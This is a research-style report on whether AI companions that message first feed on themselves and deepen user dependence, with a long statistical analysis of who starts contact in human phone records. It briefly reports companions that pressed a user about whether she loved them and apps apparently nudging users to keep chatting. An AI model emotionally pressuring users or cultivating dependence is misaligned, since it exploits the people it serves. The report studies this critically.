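# AI companions that message first, and whether they deepen one-sided dependence

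## Who starts a conversation, and what one-sided dependence is

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. Suppose a user has opened a companion app every evening for months to talk about the day. Then the app adds a feature that sends a message each afternoon asking how things are going. The user replies right away and, on most evenings, no longer opens the app. The user and the app still have about one conversation a day, but the app now starts most of them. Does a companion that messages first do so more and more often, and does its user become more dependent on it?

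The definition is based on use because much AI companionship happens on products that weren't built for it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used a dedicated companion product. People also drift into companionship. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 47.8% of the participants who shared their chat histories and did not name companionship as their main use still had at least one companion-like conversation. The number of dedicated apps has nevertheless grown, from 16 active apps in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited by Rauh, Blankvoort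 and colleagues (2026) in *Playing Games with My Heart*.

Most chatbots are reactive, meaning they only reply to messages. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, illustrates this limit with a goodbye. After two people say goodbye, either can get in touch again later, but after a user says goodbye to a reactive chatbot, it does nothing until the user sends another message. A proactive companion has another trigger, such as a clock, and can start a conversation itself.

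AI companions that message first are already in use. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One got phone notifications from her companion along the lines of "Hey, where are you?" while she was visiting her real-life boyfriend's city. Meta has tested customisable chatbots that follow up unprompted on earlier chats, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

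New York's legal definition of an AI companion, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), requires among other things that the system ask unprompted or unsolicited questions about emotions, beyond a direct response to the user. A chatbot that only answered would not meet the definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's SB 243 has no such condition and instead depends on whether a system can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. The New York wording seems to cover questions asked in the middle of a chat as well as messages that start one, but only the latter are relevant here.

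### Counting who starts

An initiative is a message or call that starts a new conversation after a silence. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that ended every reply with another question. Those questions prolong a conversation, so they don't count as initiatives here.

Researchers have to choose how long a silence must last before the next message counts as starting a conversation. *The Dynamics of Initiative in Communication Networks* (Mollgaard and Mathiesen, 2016), the main phone study of initiative between people, requires more than 24 hours. That cut-off would not work for the user above. If the evening chat ends at nine and the companion's message comes at three the next afternoon, the gap is only 18 hours, so the message counts as a follow-up and neither side ever seems to start a conversation. A cut-off of a few hours makes more sense for people who talk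 to a companion daily, but any comparison with the phone study has to allow for the difference.

Two further measures build on the initiative. Write U for a conversation that the user starts and C for one that the companion starts, and suppose that ten conversations in a row go like this:

U, U, C, U, C, C, C, U, C, C

The initiative share is the fraction of a pair's conversations that one party starts. The companion started six of the ten, so its share is 0.6 and the user's is 0.4. A run of initiatives is the number of conversations in a row that the same party starts. The companion's longest run here is three, and its current run is two. The share doesn't depend on order. If the companion had started the first six conversations and the user the last four, the companion's share would still be 0.6, but there would be one run of six and one of four. Order matters for self-reinforcement, the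 idea that starting one conversation makes a party more likely to start the next.

A system-started conversation is one that the companion opens and the user then answers, so unanswered messages don't count. If the companion in the example sent nine opening messages and the user ignored three, its share is still six out of ten. Counting all nine messages would give nine out of thirteen, or 0.69, which is closer to a measure of how persistently the app messages the user.

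A reactive chatbot has an initiative share of zero by design. The user's share is 1, and their run of initiatives lasts as long as they keep coming back. Because no other record is possible with a reactive chatbot, this one isn't evidence about the relationship, whereas between friends it might suggest that one of them had lost interest. The companion's share starts at zero, so it can only rise when a company switches on proactive messages. That first rise is not evidence of a loop, which would require the share to keep rising afterwards because of the earlier messages.

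### What counts as dependence

One-sided dependence means that a user relies on a companion in a way that is hard to give up, while the system does not need the user in return. The user may not see it as one-sided. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. She had come to think he might need companionship more than she did, partly because he sometimes messaged her first. She added that this might partly be the platform trying to nudge her into chatting. The company behind an app does gain revenue when users stay, but that does not mean it needs this particular user.

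Most studies measure dependence with questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks and measured their emotional dependence and problematic use. The emotional dependence scale takes five statements from a scale about dependence on other people and replaces the person with "the chatbot". Participants rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree, for example, that they could not bear to lose access to it. The problematic use scale has eleven statements about compulsive use and its consequences, such as lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and hiding the extent of use from family or friends. After the first week, the average scores were 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, close to the bottom of both scales. A group with averages that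 low can easily include a few people in real difficulty, and Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotionally charged conversations.

Researchers can also measure separation distress more directly. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial in which people talked every weekday to a chatbot whose level of relationship-seeking the researchers varied. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. At the end of the trial, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Their separation distress averaged 65.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 35.9 among those who just left. Some of those goodbyes were surely politeness, but they took more time than ticking a box, and they were consistent with the participants'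 own ratings.

Preferring AI to people is also a separate issue. Phang and colleagues asked ChatGPT users whether they found it more comfortable than face-to-face contact, and in a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority agreed. Fang and colleagues asked about social ties, including how many relatives and friends participants had seen or heard from in the past week. Someone could prefer the chatbot and still see as many friends as before, so a preference for AI doesn't show that contact with people has fallen.

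Dependence is different from frequent use. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, bases its test of dependence on what becomes secondary to the companion, not on frequency alone. Fang and colleagues draw a parallel with video games, where research has found that heavily involved players do better than lonely people who play casually. Phang and colleagues found that very heavy ChatGPT use correlates with more self-reported signs of dependence, but the two are still distinct.

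Proactive companions are another reason to distinguish use from dependence, because their messages can raise use on their own. A user who answers the afternoon message out of politeness has one more conversation that day, but the app may be no harder to give up than it was. Some of the questionnaires are open to the same problem. The problematic-use scale has a statement about spending progressively more time on the chatbot, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has one about spending more time with the companion than intended. A user whose phone buzzes every afternoon might truthfully agree with both and score higher without being more attached. Statements about losing access, such as becoming restless if someone prohibited the companion, are less open to this problem.

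High scores do not always indicate a companion-like bond either. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, very few participants used chatbots for companionship, but there were still emotional effects.

Enjoyment is also different from dependence. Kirk and colleagues draw on psychological research on motivation to separate liking an experience from wanting to continue it. They measured liking through ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting through separation distress, then sorted participants by whether each rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers interpret as a signal that dependency is forming. Because participants were sorted only by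 the direction of change, this group would include someone whose liking fell and whose distress rose slightly from a very low level, so 23.0% should not be read as the proportion of dependent users. The 45.2% whose liking and wanting both rose may also include dependent users, since people can depend on things they like.

### A user who waits and a user who keeps starting

Dependence on a companion that messages first could take two forms that look very different in a usage log. One user might stop opening the app, wait for it to message, and feel let down on days when it doesn't. Another might open it more and more often, with the companion's messages serving as extra reminders.

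Existing questionnaires touch on both waiting for a chatbot's message and repeatedly starting conversations. The dependence scale that Fang and colleagues used has a statement about feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot distances itself, which fits the user who waits. Their problematic-use scale has one about opening the chatbot without initially intending to use it, which fits the user who keeps starting conversations. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) develops a scale for emotional bonds with AI, and its category for expecting emotional initiative from the AI comes closest to waiting for a message.

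Some invented figures for a 30-day month show why the log alone cannot tell these users apart from one who is fine:

| User | Conversations the user starts | Conversations the companion starts | Companion's initiative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feature arrives | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the message | 5 | 25 | 0.83 |
| Keeps starting | 40 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Has tired of the app | 2 | 10 | 0.83 |

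The companion's initiative share is the same for the user who waits and the user who has tired of the app, and both now start far fewer conversations than before. The user who keeps starting conversations has twice as many as before, yet the companion's share is the lowest of the three cases that follow the new feature. So a high share is a poor sign of dependence, and a low share doesn't rule it out. The user who waits differs from the user who has lost interest in how each would react if the messages stopped.

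### Four links to test

The worry that a companion's first messages feed on themselves and deepen dependence bundles together several claims, each of which could be true or false without the others:

1. Between people, initiative reinforces itself. Whoever started the last conversation becomes likelier to start the next one because of having started the last. The rival explanation is that pairs simply differ in who tends to start, and that the tendency stays put.
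2. A companion's messages lead to more of its messages. This depends on how its maker set it up. A timer that goes off at three every afternoon will go off tomorrow whatever the user did today, whereas a system that writes more often to people who reply could build up.
3. A companion's messages change how often users start conversations. The number could fall because of them, which is crowding out, or it could rise because they bring the app to mind.
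4. Use of the companion raises dependence and reduces contact with people. These are two outcomes, and either could occur alone.

The claim about people is an analogy. If phone records show a loop between friends, that is a reason to look for one in companions. But a companion's next message depends on its software and settings, which could produce a loop even if none exists between friends.

The three claims about companions are related. If the afternoon messages replace evening conversations one for one, as they roughly do for the user at the start, total use stays the same. The messages would then not deepen dependence unless hearing from a companion affects people in some way that opening the app does not. Dependence could also deepen without a loop. One message a day on a fixed timer might be enough to get someone waiting for it, even if the messages never became more frequent.

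## Who calls and texts first between people

The evidence that initiative might reinforce itself between people comes from about 700 students at the Technical University of Denmark. Researchers had given the students smartphones, and Mollgaard and Mathiesen analysed 83 weeks of records from them, containing 972,592 calls and 3,949,710 texts. The records covered 32,412 links, or pairs of parties who had been in contact by phone. Only one party in each pair had to be in the study, so the data can include parents and old school friends as well as classmates.

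The phones came from the Copenhagen Networks Study, which also tracked where students went and who they were near. Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study* that participants agreed to use the study phone as their main one. The logs recorded who called or texted whom and when, but not the content. Logs have an advantage over asking people who usually gets in touch. Nienhaus (2026) reports in *WhatsApp data show* that many people misjudge how quickly they reply and how active they are in their chats.

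### Where one conversation ends and the next begins

Mollgaard and Mathiesen's 24-hour cut-off is not easy to justify, because the gaps between messages follow a power law from one minute up to one week. The exponent is −1.26, so a gap twice as long is about 58% less common, whether the comparison is between one hour and two or one day and two. The curve has ripples from the daily cycle of sleeping and waking, and a small peak at exactly three hours that may come from an app's automatic replies. Otherwise, no length of silence stands out as a boundary between pauses within a conversation and breaks between conversations.

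They chose 24 hours because 88% of gaps are shorter, so few messages that continue a conversation would count as initiatives by mistake. If the remaining 12% of gaps each end in an initiative, the data contain roughly 600,000 initiatives, an average of about 18 per link.

The cutoff hides who starts conversations when two people are in daily contact, as it does for people who talk to a companion every day. The results therefore mostly describe pairs who go a day or more between conversations.

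### How uneven pairs are

For each pair, Mollgaard and Mathiesen assumed that one person starts a fixed share of the conversations and the other starts the rest. Their measure of asymmetry, μ, is the smaller of the two shares. A μ of 0.5 means both are equally likely to start, and a μ of 0 means the same person always does.

Estimating μ by counting who starts each conversation exaggerates the imbalance when a pair has had few conversations. If two friends are equally likely to start and have had only four conversations, they will have started two each 37.5% of the time. The smaller share will average 31%, so a group of balanced friendships would look lopsided.

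To get around this, Mollgaard and Mathiesen estimated how μ is distributed across all pairs at once:

1. They began with a guess at what fraction of pairs has each value of μ.
2. For each pair, they worked out how probable its actual counts would be under that guess, treating every initiative as the toss of a weighted coin. Since they couldn't know which of the two was really the one who starts less, they averaged over both possibilities.
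3. They multiplied these probabilities across all pairs and had a computer adjust the guess until the product was as high as possible.

Suppose one person in a pair has started three conversations and the other nine. The probability of those counts is about 9.5% if the split is uneven (μ = 0.36) and 5.4% if it is even (μ = 0.5). The counts therefore weakly favour an uneven split. Hundreds of conversations in the same proportion would be much stronger evidence.

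The researchers also tested the method on 100 artificial data sets. Each had the same links and the same number of initiatives per link as the real data, but they randomly chose who started each conversation, using values of μ drawn from the estimated distribution. On average, the method recovered the distribution they had put in. This is good evidence that the statistics work, but it can't show that a pair's μ stays fixed over time, because the artificial data assumed it did.

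The average μ over all links was 0.282. But in 23% of the links, one side started practically all the contact, and Mollgaard and Mathiesen suspected that many of these links carried automatic texts from service providers. An earlier round of the Copenhagen study fits that suspicion. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* (Stopczynski, Sekara and colleagues, 2014) reports that students received, on average, nearly two texts for each one they sent, while their incoming and outgoing calls were about even.

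Without the fully one-sided links, the average μ rises to 0.359, so in an average pair one person starts about 36 of every 100 conversations and the other starts 64.

In the logs, an automatic sender looks the same as a friend who always gets in touch first. Mollgaard and Mathiesen's later analyses include only links with at least one initiative in each direction, so they leave out such friends along with the automatic senders. The automatic texts would have been useful for this report, since they were probably the only messages in the data that a system had started.

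### Lopsided pairs in larger data sets

Lopsided pairs also appear in much larger records than those of students at one technical university, who may not be typical. Kovanen, Saramäki and Kaski (2010), in *Reciprocity of mobile phone calls*, studied 350 million calls between 5.3 million customers of one operator over 18 weeks. They counted every call, including those made minutes after the last one, and kept only pairs in which each person had contacted the other. Among prepaid customers, one person made at least 80% of the calls in more than a quarter of pairs. This was true even among pairs with over 100 calls, where two people equally likely to call would end up that lopsided about once in a billion cases. The figures for customers billed afterwards were somewhat lower.

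Differences in how much people call overall don't account for the imbalance in who calls whom. Kovanen and colleagues kept each person's total number of outgoing calls the same and redistributed those calls among the same contacts to make each pair as even as possible. The number of very lopsided pairs fell substantially, so people could have had more balanced relationships without making more calls.

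The Danish data show a similar pattern. Mollgaard and Mathiesen calculated the share of conversations each student started across all of that student's relationships combined. The average was 0.469 with a spread of 0.082, so a typical student started between 39% and 55% of conversations. This is much closer to even than the 36 to 64 split within an average pair, so most students must have started more than half of the conversations with some people and fewer than half with others. Mollgaard and Mathiesen suggest that the average is slightly below half because parents call students more than students call parents.

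Wang, Strathman and colleagues (2011), in *Weighted reciprocity in human communication networks*, offer a reason why the same person might call one friend often and another rarely. They used records of over a billion calls made by 8 million subscribers in a European country during two months of 2008, and analysed the 8.6 million pairs in which each person had called the other at least once. For each pair, they compared the fraction of each person's calls that went to the other, rather than the number of calls in each direction.

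The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose Anna makes 100 calls in a month, 20 of them to Ben, and Ben makes 20 calls, 10 of them to Anna. Anna makes two thirds of the calls between them. But half of Ben's calls go to Anna and a fifth of hers go to him, so on Wang and colleagues' measure the imbalance is in the other direction, with a ratio of 2.5.

By that measure, 28% of pairs were close to balanced, with a ratio of at most 1.5. Another 58% had a ratio between 1.5 and 9, and the remaining 14% were extremely unbalanced, with a ratio above 9. Wang and colleagues then built artificial versions of the network. When they made everyone divide their calls equally among their contacts, the share of extremely unbalanced pairs fell from 14% to 1% and the share of balanced pairs rose from 28% to 44%. When they kept the uneven calling but reshuffled who was connected to whom, so that people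 with many contacts no longer tended to know others with many contacts, the share of extremely unbalanced pairs rose to 30%.

Much of the imbalance therefore arises because people concentrate on a few favourites, who don't always favour them in return. Ben may be closest to Anna, who is closest to someone else. This can happen without a feedback loop, since the difference in closeness could have been there from the start.

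### Runs of initiatives

Since any loop would have to show up in the order of initiatives, Mollgaard and Mathiesen also looked at runs. After one person had started a single conversation, the chance that the other would start the next was about 50%. The longer the run became, the lower this chance fell, and they fitted it with the curve

y = 0.51 × 0.92^x

where x is the length of the current run and y is the chance that the other person starts next. Each further initiative lowers the chance by 8% of its previous value, not by 8 percentage points. The curve gives these values:

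| Conversations in a row started by one person | Chance that the other starts the next |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 22% |

After one initiative, the fitted chance that the other person starts the next conversation is slightly below the 50% that Mollgaard and Mathiesen report from the data. After someone has started ten conversations in a row, the chance that they will also start the eleventh is nearly four in five. Mollgaard and Mathiesen interpret the decline in the other person's chance of starting as positive feedback that pushes people further into the role of initiator, although steady differences between pairs could also produce it.

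### When relationships end

A person who keeps getting in touch might eventually give up. To test this, researchers have to decide when a relationship is over, which is difficult because two people who have gone quiet could resume contact after the study ends. Mollgaard and Mathiesen measured silence by how active a person was with everyone else. If Anna usually started six conversations with other people between one contact with Ben and the next, they counted the relationship as over once she had started 60 with other people since her last contact with him. With this measure, a quiet holiday doesn't look like the end of all of someone's friendships.

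Among relationships with at least 15 initiatives, the chance of an ending generally rose as the current run of initiatives grew towards ten. It fell again after 12, possibly because only very committed relationships, such as those with close relatives, have runs that long. The average run before an ending was 3.2 initiatives, a figure jokingly called the "ghosting factor".

Chance could account for much of that average. If a pair had a constant 36 to 64 split and the order of calls were random, the current run at a randomly chosen moment would average about 2.3 calls. More lopsided pairs would have longer runs. The 3.2 average therefore doesn't show how many unreturned calls it takes to end a friendship, and the rise in endings as a run gets longer is better evidence.

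Even the rise doesn't establish that one-sided initiative causes relationships to end. The study counts an initiative even if nobody answers it. Three texts sent to Ben over three weeks count as a run of three whether he ignored them all or each led to a long, friendly exchange. If he ignored them, he may have lost interest before the run began, and that would explain both the run and the end of the relationship.

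Other phone records do support a connection between two-way contact and lasting ties. *The Dynamics of a Mobile Phone Network* (2007), which used a year of calls, found that reciprocity was the best predictor of whether a tie would persist among the network features it examined. *Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts* (2011) found that ties were more likely to survive into the next period if they were reciprocated, stronger or recently active, and more likely to disappear if they were new. But reciprocity in these papers means that calls go in both directions, which could be true even if one person always calls first and the other always calls back.

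### What happens within a conversation

The runs in the Danish study build up over days or weeks. People also call and text in quick bursts, in which calls and texts follow very different patterns. Karsai, Kaski and Kertész (2012), in *Correlated dynamics in egocentric communication networks*, examined 634 million calls and 209 million texts over 182 days. In their main comparison, a burst was a series of calls with gaps of at most ten minutes, or a series of texts with gaps of at most five. Most bursts involved only two people.

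Within bursts, calls were more one-sided than the pair's overall balance would predict, while texts were more evenly divided. The result for texts is to be expected, because each text carries information in only one direction and a conversation requires replies. On a call both people can talk, so the other person doesn't need to call back.

Karsai and colleagues tested whether the one-sided bursts of calls were just people reaching an answering machine and trying again. After they removed calls shorter than about four seconds, the busier caller's share of a burst was still about 10 percentage points higher than chance would produce.

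They explain this by supposing that one person has something to settle and keeps calling until it is settled. In their model, if a burst continues after n calls, the person who began it makes the next call with probability n/(n + 1), which is 50% after one call and 90% after nine. For texts, the same formula gives the probability that the direction switches. In pairs whose calls or texts were about even overall, the model closely matched the balance of real bursts, but it missed a pattern in very short bursts of texts.

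The call model describes a form of self-reinforcement, but it concerns persistence over a single errand, so it doesn't support a loop in who starts conversations. A whole burst of calls falls well inside Mollgaard and Mathiesen's 24 hours. If someone rings a friend five times in half an hour to arrange a lift home, the five calls count as at most one initiative, and the same person may well wait for the friend to call the following week.

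Bursts also make it hard to compare the Danish figures with studies that count every call or text. A few urgent errands can make a pair's calls look lopsided, and the back-and-forth of ordinary texting can hide that the same person nearly always writes first.

In *Temporal patterns of reciprocity in communication networks*, Chowdhary, Andres and colleagues (2022) measured how often consecutive calls or texts between the same two people changed direction. In a public four-week extract of the Copenhagen data, the direction changed in 44% of consecutive pairs of calls and 74% of consecutive pairs of texts. For retweets on Twitter, which people mostly use to broadcast, the figure was only 10%.

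How evenly two people split their calls limits how often the caller can change from one call to the next, but doesn't determine how often it does. If one person makes 36% of the calls and chance alone decides the order, the caller changes about 46% of the time. If the two alternate as much as they can, it changes about 72% of the time, because each call from the person who calls less can fall between two calls from the other.

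Chowdhary and colleagues also found that changes of direction in texting came about half a day apart on average, compared with 1.25 days for repeated texts in the same direction. Replies therefore come in clusters, while texts that follow an unanswered text are more spread out. Of the patterns they measured, an unanswered text followed by another days later is the closest to one person repeatedly starting contact, but they set no minimum silence between texts, so the two can't be equated.

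Shuffling the times of messages, with or without also shuffling who was in contact with whom, made the direction change less often than in the real texts and emails. The researchers concluded that memory drives reciprocity, meaning that people tend to go back to those they have contacted before. A simulated network with this kind of memory came close to the real figure for calls but fell short for texts. Such memory affects whom someone contacts, but it doesn't imply that starting the last conversation makes a person more likely to start the next.

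### People who start more conversations

Most students started about half of their conversations, but a few percent started only about 25%, and some started 70%. Mollgaard and Mathiesen examined whether students who started more conversations also had more friends contacting them. The study had followed some students for longer than others, which would have skewed a simple count of contacts, so they took each set of 20 consecutive conversations that other people started with a student and counted how many different people had started them.

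Among people involved in at least 200 initiatives, the number of distinct friends correlated with initiative share at 0.35, rising from about 8 at the low end of the initiative scale to about 12 at the high end. Mollgaard and Mathiesen describe this as a reward for taking the initiative and suggest that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They may be right, but a correlation of 0.35 leaves nearly 90% of the variation unexplained, and the direction of cause is unclear because someone with more friends has more people to contact in the first place. Kovanen and colleagues also found that the person with more contacts tended to be the more active caller in a pair.

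The count also measures how many people contact a student, not how close they are to the student. A student whose three best friends each called every week would score lower than one who heard from 12 acquaintances twice a year.

Personality explains a little of who starts. Of the "Big Five" personality traits, which the students reported in a questionnaire, extraversion had the highest correlation with initiative share, at 0.26 with a margin of 0.06. Conscientiousness (0.13, with a margin of 0.10) and neuroticism (0.11, with a margin of 0.07) came next, but neither is clearly different from zero. Openness and agreeableness had even lower correlations. Gender seems to matter even less. In *Gender Differences in Communication Behaviors, Spatial Proximity Patterns, and Mobility Habits* (2016), men and women were equally likely to start calls. Women were more likely to start texts, but the difference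 only just reached statistical significance.

### What the phone logs miss

Most contact between friends doesn't appear in call logs. In *FRIENDS*, a study in which 106 adults reported on their contacts several times a day, 70.5% of contacts with friends were in person. About two thirds of the rest were text-based and one third were phone or video calls, so calls made up only about a tenth of all contacts.

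Call and text logs leave out meetings, which can distort who appears to start contact. If Anna always texts and Ben always drops by, the log shows only Anna starting contact, even though the friendship is quite even. Mollgaard and Mathiesen acknowledge that leaving out meetings and online platforms might make relationships look more asymmetric than they are. It can also make a reply look like a new conversation. If two people spend Saturday together and one texts thanks on Sunday, the log may show only a text after several days of silence.

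Combining calls with texts, as Mollgaard and Mathiesen did, helps with some of this. Stopczynski and colleagues found that the lists of people a student called and people they texted overlapped by only 0.37 on average, where 1 would mean identical lists. A study of calls alone would have missed many relationships and recorded only part of the contact in others.

The other large gap is messaging apps. According to *Engineering Social Networks* (2026), text messages were a far more common way of keeping in touch when the students were using their phones than they are now. A similar study today would need to include WhatsApp and its competitors. In *Development and evaluation of Dona, a privacy-preserving donation platform for messaging data* (2025), Hakobyan, Hillmann and colleagues collected the timing and length of messages from 85 people who donated their WhatsApp or Facebook chats. Participants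 sent about as many words as they received, with a median deviation from an even split of 0.01 for WhatsApp.

This need not contradict the 36 to 64 split, because the two figures measure different things. Hakobyan and colleagues counted words, and someone who never writes first can still write half the words in a conversation. They also asked WhatsApp users for only their five to seven most important chats and excluded any chat in which one side wrote more than 90% of the words. Each person's figure was a median over several chats, so chats in which they wrote more than the friend could offset chats in which they wrote less. The donated data include the time of every message, so researchers could use them to count who writes first after a silence.

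## Whether taking the initiative once makes it likelier next time

Mollgaard and Mathiesen base their case for a loop between people on the falling curve for runs of initiatives, but the curve would also fall if every pair had a fixed split in who starts conversations and starting one never changed anyone's behaviour. Long runs come mostly from lopsided pairs, where the person who has just started ten conversations in a row is nearly always the one who starts most of them anyway.

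Economists face the same problem in explaining employment. A woman who worked last year is more likely to work this year than a woman who didn't. Working may have changed her prospects, for instance by giving her skills that raise her wage, or she may have been more inclined to work all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first explanation true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. For initiative, true state dependence corresponds to self-reinforcement, and spurious state dependence to steady differences.

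The two explanations differ on whether a temporary intervention has lasting effects. Heckman's example is a policy that reduces unemployment for a short time. If being unemployed makes people more likely to be unemployed later, the policy has lasting benefits, but if people simply differ in their risk, the benefits end with the policy. Likewise, if calling first makes someone more likely to do it again, persuading the quieter friend to call first for a few weeks could change the friendship permanently. If the friends simply differ in how likely they are to call, they would return to their old pattern as soon as the persuasion stopped.

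### How the curve falls without feedback

Suppose that in one group of pairs, both people are equally likely to start a conversation, and in another group, one person in each pair starts 80% of conversations. The order is random in both groups. The table shows how often the current run has a given length in 1,000 conversations from each group.

| Length of current run | Occurrences in even pairs | Occurrences in lopsided pairs | Chance that the other person starts next, both groups combined |
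|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 320 | 50% |
| 2 | 250 | 160 | 43% |
| 5 | 31 | 66 | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 21 | 21% |

In the even pairs, the chance that the other person starts next is 50% however long the run. In the lopsided pairs, it falls from 50% towards 20%, because a longer run is more likely to belong to the person who usually starts. The lopsided pairs also account for nearly all the runs of ten. The combined figure therefore falls from 50% to 21%, although nobody in either group has become more likely to start.

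The same reasoning applies to any mix of pairs. The derivation and figures below are this report's own and do not appear in Mollgaard and Mathiesen's study.

Let p be the fixed chance that Anna starts any given conversation with Ben, and let q = 1 − p be the chance that Ben does. For Anna to be on a run of exactly k, Ben must have started one conversation and Anna the next k, which has probability q × p^k. The corresponding probability for Ben is p × q^k. For the run to end there, the other person must start the next conversation, which multiplies Anna's term by q and Ben's by p. Writing E for the average over all pairs gives:

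chance of a switch after a run of k = E[p^k q² + q^k p²] / E[p^k q + q^k p]

Pairs with more conversations count more in this average because they contribute more runs. The formula also requires the record to include the start of each run.

When k is 1, the numerator is pq² + qp², which equals pq because p and q add up to 1, and the denominator is 2pq. The answer is therefore exactly one half for every pair, and so for any mix of pairs. This is because runs alternate between the two people, so each has the same number of them. Anna's runs end after one conversation with probability q and Ben's with probability p, so the overall probability is the average of p and q, which is one half.

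The 50% switch rate that Mollgaard and Mathiesen observed after a single initiative is therefore no evidence of feedback. It is even evidence against one simple kind, in which whoever started last automatically starts again a fifth of the time and the pair's usual split decides the rest. The chance of a switch after one initiative would then be 40%, whatever the mix of pairs. Mollgaard and Mathiesen's fitted curve gives 47%, which would allow a much weaker effect, with the last starter automatically starting again about 6% of the time instead of 20%.

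### Matching the published curve

The curve falls more steeply when pairs differ more in how they split the initiative. If every pair had the average split of 36 to 64, the chance of a switch would level off at 36%. The published curve falls to 22% after ten initiatives, so if taking the initiative once doesn't make it likelier next time, some pairs must be considerably more lopsided than average.

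A convenient way to describe such variation is the Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(a, a) is centred on an even split, and the larger a is, the more closely pairs cluster around the centre. If p follows this distribution, the formula simplifies to

chance of a switch after a run of k = (a + 1) / (2a + k + 1)

With a = 3, the person who starts fewer conversations starts 34.4% of them on average, fairly close to the 35.9% that Mollgaard and Mathiesen estimated after excluding fully one-sided links. With a = 4, the average is 36.3%. The table compares both with the published fit.

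| Length of run | Steady differences, a = 3 | Steady differences, a = 4 | Published fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

With a = 3, steady differences alone come within about three percentage points of the published fit at every run length shown. They also match the observed 50% at a run of one, which the fit misses. With a = 4, the curve is slightly too flat and ends about four points too high.

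We would expect a fall of roughly this size from pairs as uneven as those in the Danish data, even if starting a conversation had no effect on who started the next. But the agreement doesn't prove that steady differences explain the whole fall, because a = 3 is a choice that happens to fit well, and real pairs may not follow a Beta distribution. The value a = 4 is nearer to the estimated average, but it isn't necessarily better, because that average counts every pair once, while the curve gives more weight to pairs who talk more.

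Mollgaard and Mathiesen could have made a better comparison by plotting the same run-length curve for their 100 artificial data sets, in which every pair's split was fixed. This would have shown how far the curve falls when there is no feedback, without assuming a Beta distribution.

### Pólya's urn

Even a perfect match would not have ruled out feedback, because Pólya's urn, a model based only on feedback, can produce the same curve. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) write in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* that the mathematician George Pólya began with the idea that one case of an infectious disease makes further cases more likely, because the infected person may pass it on. Pólya's *Sur quelques points de la théorie des probabilités* (1930) is one of the early sources for this work.

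An urn contains three red balls and three black balls. Before each conversation, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. If the ball is red, Anna starts the conversation, and if it is black, Ben does. Anna has a 50% chance of starting the first conversation. If she does, four of the seven balls are now red, so her chance of starting the second is 57%. If she starts that one too, her chance of starting the third is 63%.

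This is pure self-reinforcement. Every pair begins with an identical urn, so all later differences between pairs come from who happened to start earlier conversations.

The urn nevertheless looks like a set of fixed splits, because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, not on their order. For example, the probability that Anna starts two conversations and then Ben starts one is 3/6 × 4/7 × 3/8, or 3/28. If Ben's conversation comes in the middle, the probability is 3/6 × 3/7 × 4/8, also 3/28. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the general proof. Probability theorists call such a sequence exchangeable.

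A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti provides the link to steady differences; a classic source is his *La prévision* (1937). For outcomes of two kinds, the theorem says that any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever has the same probabilities as picking a value of p at random and then repeatedly tossing a coin with that fixed chance of heads. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) shows that, for Pólya's urn, p follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each color. An urn that starts with three red and three black balls therefore produces the same sequences, with exactly the same probabilities, as a population of pairs whose fixed splits follow Beta(3, 3).

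The formula for the curve follows from counting balls. Suppose Ben starts one conversation and Anna starts the next k. The original three balls of each colour have become four black and 3 + k red, so Ben's chance of starting the next conversation is 4/(7 + k), which is the formula for steady differences with a = 3. Since order doesn't affect the probabilities, the average is the same whether these conversations take place in the first week of a friendship or after several years.

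No analysis of who started each conversation can separate these two explanations, however long the record. Heckman notes the same limit for employment histories. The curve therefore neither proves nor refutes feedback between people. This removes the main evidence for the analogy between AI companions and people.

### What the same numbers would mean

Under the steady-differences explanation, a low *a* means that pairs vary a lot in who starts, while under the urn explanation it means that each initiative has a large effect on the next. The urn can add a fraction of a ball each time, and *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the result for additions of any size. For example, starting with one ball of each colour and adding a third of a ball each time is equivalent to starting with three of each and adding one.

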